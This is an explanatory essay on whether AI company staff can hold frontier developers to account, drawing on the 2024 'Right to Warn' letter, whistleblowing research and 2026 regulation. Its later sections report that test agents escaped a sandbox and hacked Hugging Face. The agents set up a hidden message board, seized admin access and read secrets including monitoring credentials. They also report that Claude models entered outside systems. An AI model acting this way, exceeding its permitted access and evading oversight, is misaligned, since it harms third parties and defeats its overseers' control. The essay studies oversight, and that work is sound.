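# Employees as a check on AI companies: what staff can do when government oversight is weak

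## The claim that staff can hold AI companies to account

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The signatories argued that so long as no government effectively oversees these companies, current and former staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", and asked the companies to stop hindering them from doing so.

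Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign openly. The six anonymous signatories all came from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Every current OpenAI employee who signed therefore did so anonymously, which suggests they thought it was risky to give their names. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

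The signatories argued that AI carries risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous systems, which could end in human extinction. They said AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and they did not believe that specially designed corporate structures would overcome those incentives. They also said the companies know much that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are, but had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees know some of it too, but the signatories said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and no law yet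 covered many of the risks that worried them.

They called on the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit (shares, for example, that an employee has already earned).
2. The company will facilitate a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
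3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an independent organisation, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property receive appropriate protection.
4. If other processes have failed and a current or former employee then makes confidential information about risks public, the company will not retaliate.

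In the last principle, the signatories conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that once there is an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should raise concerns through it initially. Until then, they wrote, staff should keep their freedom to go to the public. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, or how long an employee must wait before concluding that it has failed. A company that opens an internal hotline could claim that staff must now use it first. An employee could answer that a hotline ending in the legal department falls short of the second principle, because it reaches neither a regulator nor anyone independent.

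All four principles are addressed to companies rather than to a legislature. They are meant to make it safe and practical for staff to speak, but they don't oblige a board or a regulator to act on what it hears. TIME reported that an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google DeepMind did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

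### What holding a company to account involves

People use "accountable" for almost anything they approve of in an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one that an observer could check. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about European officials and agencies, but the definition does not require the actor to be a public body.

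A company that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but Bovens would not call this accountability unless a particular body can question the company about the report. He also requires that the company could face consequences, since otherwise it is merely volunteering information. The consequence does not have to be a fine, and having to answer in front of television cameras can count. The forum does not have to impose it directly either. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce anything, but can expose mismanagement to a parliament that then puts pressure on a minister. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later paper, divides the relation into the same steps of explanation, questioning with judgement, and consequences. It also cites the scholar Olsen, who says that somebody first has to build the capacity to impose sanctions.

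By this standard, staff are seldom the forum that holds a company to account. An employee can question executives at a company meeting, but the executives may decline to answer, and one employee cannot penalise them. Staff usually either give information to a forum that has power but lacks facts, or put pressure on the company by withholding their labour, whether by refusing a project, striking or leaving.

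OpenAI's board in 2023 illustrates how much a forum may depend on being informed. The board could dismiss the chief executive, about as heavy a consequence as a company's own rules allow. But Helen Toner, a member at the time, later said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it could not know how well they worked. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* (Verma and Tiku, 2024) reported her account in the Washington Post. A forum can also fail to make a consequence last. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the company rehired him soon afterwards, and three board members who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

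Withholding labour brings staff closer to being a forum themselves, especially when many act together. They judge the company's conduct and penalise the company for it. The company is not obliged to explain itself to them, although managers who fear losing a large part of their workforce may do so anyway.

Bovens's definition of accountability fits the letter awkwardly, because it covers what an actor has already done, while the signatories worried mostly about harm that had not happened yet. Nobody can call a company to account after human extinction. A forum can, however, examine past conduct that bears on the future, such as a safety test that the company skipped or a misleading statement to its board. This suggests that an employee who can point to a particular decision gives a forum more to examine than one who reports a general sense of alarm. Bovens also says that actors who expect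 a bad verdict often adjust beforehand, which is how scrutiny of past acts could lower future risk.

### Whistleblowing, voice and exit

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. They wrote that whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. They added that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves and have to rely on informal power. Most staff are in the same position under Bovens's scheme.

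Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing is wider than the law's. It includes reports of conduct that is legal but wrong, which the letter's signatories said whistleblower statutes neglect. But the member must believe the practice lies outside the organisation's rightful authority, so someone who merely dislikes a decision and suggests a better one is dissenting without blowing the whistle. This line is hard to draw at AI companies. An engineer who reports that the company released a model without the tests it had promised is blowing the whistle on almost any reading, but one who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may be describing something immoral or may be disagreeing with a business strategy. Near and Miceli concede that legitimacy depends on who is judging.

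In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman drew a broader distinction between two active responses to an organisation in decline. Voice is trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or protesting, and exit is leaving it. Staff who use voice can tell management what is wrong, but doing so takes effort and invites reprisal. Exit is often easier where other employers are hiring, but a departure does not by itself explain its cause. A credible threat to leave strengthens a complaint, while actual departures remove the people most likely to complain. Fortune (2024) reported in October of that year that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months up to August. Each departure may have sent a signal, but together they also left fewer people inside the company whose job was to object.

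Staff who object have at least five courses open to them. They differ in who hears the objection and in what the objector risks.

The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that senior OpenAI leaders had raised fears of retaliation by Altman. Verma and Tiku note that these warnings came before his removal. Some scholars do not consider internal complaints like these whistleblowing, but Near and Miceli do, at least when the complaints go beyond the employee's immediate supervisor.

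An employee who reports to a regulator is telling a public body with legal powers, and the information need not become public. Under the European Union's AI Act, an employee who believes the company has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites this right as an example.

In a public disclosure, an insider tells the public what they know, usually under their own name. For example, after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He also said that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was fit to publish.

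A leak also sends information out of the company, but without permission and usually anonymously. It may serve the public or only the leaker, and outsiders often cannot tell which. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. They could not establish what the two had supposedly leaked, and the company's allegation alone does not show what the researchers did.

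A public resignation combines leaving with speaking out. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and said, as quoted in Fortune, that safety culture there had "taken a back seat to shiny products". His statement was a judgement that gave regulators little to investigate. Such resignations can attract a lot of attention while revealing few facts.

### The argument in five premises

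The letter's central sentence compresses an argument that one can set out in five steps:

1. Government oversight of frontier AI companies is not effective.
2. Staff hold information about these companies that outsiders lack.
3. Staff can pass this information on, or withhold their labour, at a cost they can bear.
4. Someone with power over the company then acts.
5. What staff press for serves the public.

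The signatories asserted premise 1 and argued for premise 2. They treated premise 3 as false at the time of writing but as something the companies could make true, which is the purpose of the four principles. They wrote very little about the other two premises. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could guide the companies well enough to contain the risks, and they assumed that employees who raise concerns are right to do so.

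Premises 2 to 5 can each fail while the others hold. Staff may know no more than a well-placed outsider, either because the company gives an outside evaluator the same access or because it divides the work so finely that few employees see the whole (premise 2). They may know a great deal but stay silent because of their contracts, as with the exit agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, or because they fear dismissal (premise 3). That fear is relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026. Staff may speak freely and change nothing (premise 4). Or they may get what they ask for, but the demand may turn out to have been self-serving or mistaken (premise 5).

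The argument therefore works only when all four premises hold. If, for illustration, each held in seven serious cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about one case in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

People are more willing to speak when they expect somebody to act. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of American federal employees, conducted by the board that oversees the federal merit system. About 80% of respondents named effectiveness as one of the two factors that would matter most in deciding whether to report wrongdoing, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli's own earlier work with a colleague similarly found that willingness to complain again was associated with a perceived change in managers' attitudes, but not with having suffered retaliation. The survey respondents were civil servants forty years ago, reporting on their own motives,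 and they had job protections that AI researchers lack. Still, the finding raises a doubt about the letter, whose four principles deal almost entirely with the risks of speaking. If engineers today resemble those civil servants, a company could adopt all four principles and still hear little from staff who expect no response.

A more serious problem is that weak oversight (premise 1) undermines premise 4, which requires someone to act on what staff know. The letter presents weak government as the reason staff matter, but a regulator with powers is also the most obvious recipient for their information. The weaker oversight is, the fewer forums remain, and insiders have to fall back on boards, courts, legislators, journalists, investors and customers. Most of these can impose only some kinds of consequence, and none has inspecting AI companies as its main task. An effective regulator would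 therefore reduce the need for staff to act as a check, while making them more useful in that role.

The two routes open to staff also depend on the premises to different degrees. Passing on information requires staff to know something outsiders do not, and a forum to receive it. The forum can check the claim before acting on it, so a mistaken or self-interested employee does limited damage. Withholding labour works even if the public already knows everything, and it needs no regulator, because staff put pressure on the company themselves and only the company has to give way. But nobody checks the employees' judgement before it takes effect, so it matters much more whether what they want serves the public.

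The claim that staff can hold AI companies to account needs more support if it means that they are the main check than if it means that they are one useful check among several. The letter's phrase, "among the few", falls somewhere between the two. TIME went further than the letter when it paraphrased the signatories as saying that employees are the "only ones" who can hold the companies accountable. Lawrence Lessig, the signatories' pro bono lawyer, made a weaker claim when he called employees "an important line of safety defense".

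Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, whose report grew out of a request by California's governor, support only a weak version of the claim. They cite the letter and favor protecting whistleblowers, in part because a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. But they list this protection as one means of transparency, alongside third-party evaluation and information published by the companies. They point out that most of what outsiders learn about a developer comes from the developer itself, by choice or under a requirement, and that employees disclose information only in exceptional circumstances.

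The weak conclusion is easy to support. It requires only some cases in which an insider's warning or refusal led to an improvement, and it can be true even if government oversight is effective. The strong conclusion requires premise 1 to be true and the other four to hold dependably, even when the person who knows of a danger has a mortgage, a large unvested stake in the company and no contacts in the press. It is also much harder to test, because there is usually no record for outsiders to study when an insider notices a danger and says nothing. Even a long list of famous warnings therefore cannot show what share of the dangers that staff saw were ever reported to anyone who could act.

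## How far government oversight is absent

When the thirteen signatories published their letter in June 2024, the European Union's AI Act had not yet entered into force and no American state had a law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. By December 2026 the EU and several states had such laws, and California was suing OpenAI. But the signatories wrote about *effective* oversight, which also requires governments to be able to find out whether companies obey the law.

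Effective oversight involves at least four powers: to demand answers and documents from a company, to send officials or independent auditors to examine its systems and records, to penalise it, and to stop it from training or releasing a model. In Bovens's terms, the first two serve the questioning part of accountability, while the last two are consequences. The difference between asking and inspecting matters for staff because, if an authority can only ask, the company writes the answers, and officials without a contact inside may not notice what those answers leave out.

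### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission some form of all four powers over general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It may also require the company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but a company in San Francisco could still train the model and use it internally.

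The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dealing with that summer's incidents has been harder. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) used a previously unknown flaw to get from the test environment onto the open internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic afterwards reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

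The Commission questioned both companies about these incidents in October and sent further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. But she still lacked an overall picture of how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

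By early December the Commission had still used only its power to request information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

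Any such case will face a dispute about scope, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The experts Hardwareluxx cites therefore doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Even on this reading, a dangerous failure that stayed inside the laboratory could fall outside the Act, and perhaps only the company and its staff would know about it.

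### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let officials inspect a model or order a company to withhold one.

People outside a company can detect some breaches of a law like this, such as a missing document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. But outsiders usually can't tell that a published document is false unless they have seen the tests.

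California's largest case so far does not appear to depend on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate the AI industry. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has yet tested the allegations.

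Bonta had already tried to get the facts by subpoena. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

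The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) asked anyone with information about such incidents to come forward, and his office repeated the request when it sued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Insiders who ran the tests are best placed to say whether the company "missed" the signs because its monitoring was poor, or "ignored" them and carried on despite knowing of a danger.

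Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for the most drastic remedy, an injunction that would temporarily bar OpenAI from developing frontier models unless a third party oversees the work (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Neither he nor Bonta can halt a model without persuading a judge.

More state laws are coming. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two auditing bills in September 2026. He also ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the audits were probably not yet compulsory in December. New York's RAISE Act, another frontier safety law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has had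 little to enforce. Illinois has also passed one, SB 315. Whether these laws last depends partly on Congress.

### Washington

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI and other developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described reports on 30 September that the inquiry would probably escalate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only voluntarily.

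The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, and it sets no penalty for companies that break it. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CBS News reports that the companies committed to "robust internal controls" in the accord, and that its text describes it as a "statement of principles".

A broken promise can still have legal consequences. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, and another attorney general could say the same of a company that signed the accord and neglected its controls. To win, the attorney general would need to show what the controls were like, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

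The leading proposal for binding federal rules is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill grew out of a longer draft that the two published in June. Under that draft, licensed auditors would check each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, personnel and systems, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). No American authority currently has a comparable right of inspection.

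The proposals are weaker on stopping a model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill, which then leaked. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that it would let the federal government halt training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single federal court that catastrophe was imminent and no milder measure would work. The order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin grants that Anthropic has reason to fear giving wide discretion to an administration that has been hostile to it. He would therefore leave the power to stop a model with the states, or at least let state attorneys general petition the court.

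### Pre-emption and the midterm elections

Congress could also reduce oversight by overriding, or pre-empting, state law. The June draft would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States use these obligations to find out what companies are doing, so a weak federal law with this clause could leave officials knowing less than they do now.

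On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn the clause into a floor. State laws more protective than the federal one would then survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Keith also quoted Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

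Washington can block a state law without passing a federal one, as Fiefia had already seen. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that his bill on frontier AI cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". An executive order of December 2025 also set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that a president has no authority to override state law in this way.

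Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, taking at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena AI companies, and Democrats have already named the companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for oversight.

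Legislation will be harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither chamber's majority reaches the two-thirds required to override a veto from Trump, who opposes slowing AI development. Congress will therefore probably obtain more information well before it gives any agency the power to inspect or stop a model. It has also not settled who will ask the questions. Some incoming House chairs oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee, lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he wants one.

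The state results may matter sooner. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The California suit shows how much an attorney general can attempt under general consumer and nuisance law.

### Whether "absent" is still accurate

The table sets out the position in early December 2026 for the authorities that have investigated or sued, and for the main federal arrangements.

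| Authority or arrangement | Obtain information | Inspect | Penalise | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, in use since August | Yes, not yet used | Fines up to 3% of yearly sales, none so far | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU only; not yet used |
| California attorney general | Incident reports to the state, and subpoenas | Not under SB 53; auditing bills signed in September | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; penalties sought in court under general law | Only through a court order |
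| Florida attorney general | Subpoenas | No standing power | Through the courts | Injunction requested |
| FTC | Yes, investigation under way | No programme for AI models | Through orders and courts, under general law | Only through orders or courts |
| Commerce Department's AI center | Only if companies agree | Only if companies agree | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | No |
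| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Incident reports | Independent verifiers | Up to $1 million a day in the June draft | Apparently only in an emergency |

On this evidence, oversight is not absent. A critic of the letter could also argue that oversight worked in 2026 without whistleblowers. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, the victim. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then published accounts of their incidents, journalists told the Commission about others, and an outside group raised the alleged breach of SB 53. As far as the public record shows, none of these disclosures began with an employee going to a regulator.

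The usual reply is that a rule has no effect until someone reveals a breach. The events of 2026 support this only in part, because they show that the person who reveals it need not be an employee. But each of these failures left a trace outside the company, such as an intruder on another firm's servers or a gap on a public web page. If a manager shortens an internal test or softens its results, there is no victim to complain and nothing for an outsider to find. Virkkunen and Bonta used their formal powers for months and still said they did not know the extent of the problem.

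Staff cannot fill every gap in government oversight. If OpenAI really did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, probably nobody inside the company could have reported it at the time. In that case, better monitoring of the agents would have helped more than a whistleblower hotline.

Premise 1 is therefore false for regulators' power to ask questions and increasingly false for their power to impose penalties, but still largely true for their power to inspect companies and to stop a model. Where regulators can already question and penalize companies, staff are becoming their sources. An engineer can tell investigators which documents to demand and whether the company's answers were complete. If audits become compulsory, some staff will not have to volunteer information, because auditors with access to personnel can ask them for it.

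Government oversight is weaker when it comes to stopping a model. Grande (2026) reported that when the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for tighter rules on 30 November, they pointed to pauses their companies had chosen to make. Wiblin argues that events will often move too fast for governments, which makes objections from staff more important. That seems right for decisions about whether to train or release a model, at least until a court grants an order like the one Florida wants. An engineer who knows of a falsified test can report it to the AI Office or to Bonta in 2026, whereas in 2024 she had few options beyond management and the press. But if she believes next month's training run should not start, she will probably have to begin with her colleagues and managers, because no American official can forbid the run without first persuading a judge.

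## What staff know that outsiders do not

For the letter's argument to work, premise 2 must mean that staff know facts that bear on safety and that outsiders are unlikely to discover in time. It is not enough that staff know things the public does not, because that is true in any industry. Whether the premise holds depends on the kind of fact, and six kinds matter most at AI companies.

| What staff may know | Could an outsider discover it? |
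|---|---|
| What an unreleased model can do, or that it exists | Seldom, unless the company announces it, someone leaks it or the model causes trouble elsewhere |
| How the company uses its best models internally | Hardly at all |
| That a model failed a safety test | Partly, because outsiders can test the released version but not earlier ones |
| That managers cut testing short | Only by inference, for example from a hurried release |
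| That security is weak | Sometimes, if an attacker or an independent researcher finds the weakness |
| That an incident happened | Often, if it harmed someone outside; otherwise seldom |

Bommasani and colleagues name security practices and testing before release among the areas where the public lacks information. In *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, Constantin (2026) writes that the lawmakers cited a New York Times report about testing at OpenAI. According to the Times, executives had told two worried employees that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Nobody could have learned of that exchange from the company's public documents.

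Outsiders may not be able to reproduce a failed internal test even once a model is on sale, because the public version comes with instructions and safeguards that the same model may lack during internal tests. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how readily its models tried to break into surrounding systems during a cybersecurity test. It wrote in its technical report on the incident that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. That drop is good for customers, but a researcher who tests only the public product could miss behaviour that staff have seen.

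Outsiders know least about internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They argue that the most capable systems will always exist inside the companies first, and that companies have a growing reason to keep them there. A system that speeds up AI research gives its owner a lead over competitors, so the owner may prefer not to sell them access, and some systems might never leave the company. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in what they could find out, and quote an international expert report on AI safety which concluded that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

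They wrote in April 2025, before California or the EU could enforce rules on frontier models, but the July attack suggests that the gap persists. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it used only internally and did not intend to release. The public could not have tested that model, and the people running it were best placed to notice how it tended to behave.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

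Nobody appears to have counted who first notices safety failures at AI companies, and there are probably still too few public cases for a count to be informative. Researchers have better data on who first notices fraud.

The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked for the person or organization that first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at American companies. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, reasoning that lawyers sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so few serious frauds would be missed. They kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. The frauds in the remaining cases are alleged because the companies settled before any verdict.

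For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles. They credited whoever prompted the revelation, even if someone else became famous for it. For instance, Sherron Watkins is widely known as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

Dyck and colleagues found that employees had uncovered 17% of the frauds, more than industry regulators (13%), the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets (7%). Others exposed the remaining 83%, though the researchers note that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of them.

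Having inside knowledge raised an actor's probability of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. But when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the advantage became statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the media's share rose to 24%. They take this to mean that the difficulty of gathering information keeps only smaller cases from coming out, because people without inside access manage to get the information when enough money is at stake.

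The share of frauds each group uncovers also varies with incentives. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, employees uncovered 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The researchers found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave employees in the same period had any effect.

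More recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which asks its members about cases they have investigated. The report covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly 24% of the cases. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips, so outsiders who deal with an organisation often notice fraud too.

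The fraud data make it plausible that staff would be one important source of information about AI companies among several. The data can't show much more, partly because both samples include only frauds that came to light. If employees saw 1,000 frauds and reported 40, the other 960 might appear in neither study.

Employees' share of detections is also a poor guide to how many problems are detected overall. Financial auditors have a legal role and decades of practice, while auditing of AI models has barely begun. Employees' share could therefore be higher at AI companies than at banks simply because auditors and regulators find fewer problems, even if no more employees speak up.

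Fraud also differs from AI risk in that it is illegal, leaves a trail of payments, and causes losses that investigators can usually measure afterwards. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to train may be describing something lawful that has not yet hurt anyone. The typical fraud in ACFE's data ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median loss was $104,000. A company can recover from that, whereas the letter's signatories feared irreversible harm.

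The employer is also usually the victim in ACFE's cases, so it has good reason to welcome a tip. Dyck and colleagues studied companies accused of misleading their investors, and those cases are closer to that of an AI company whose own managers took the risk.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for premise 2, because an outsider knew about the breach before OpenAI did.

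Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using such a board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

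Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. People at OpenAI saw each of them, so "missed" is only half right. The company's responders had identified a message board a week before the outage. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or see why communication between agents mattered. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

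Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its part, Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had by then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model powered them. Journalists also relied on Hugging Face's account, which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relayed on 20 July.

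On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI's responders to another run of the cybersecurity test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own breach, and that its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI connected the two events only after this reply. Neither company knew what had happened until they combined Hugging Face's evidence of the harm with OpenAI's evidence of the cause. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

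For some time, Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed more about the attack than OpenAI did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in late July. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that it still left out the exact instructions researchers had given the agents. Any employee who worked on the test could presumably have supplied those instructions.

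The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, this attack had no outside victim who could announce it, so the public has had to rely on what OpenAI chose to say.

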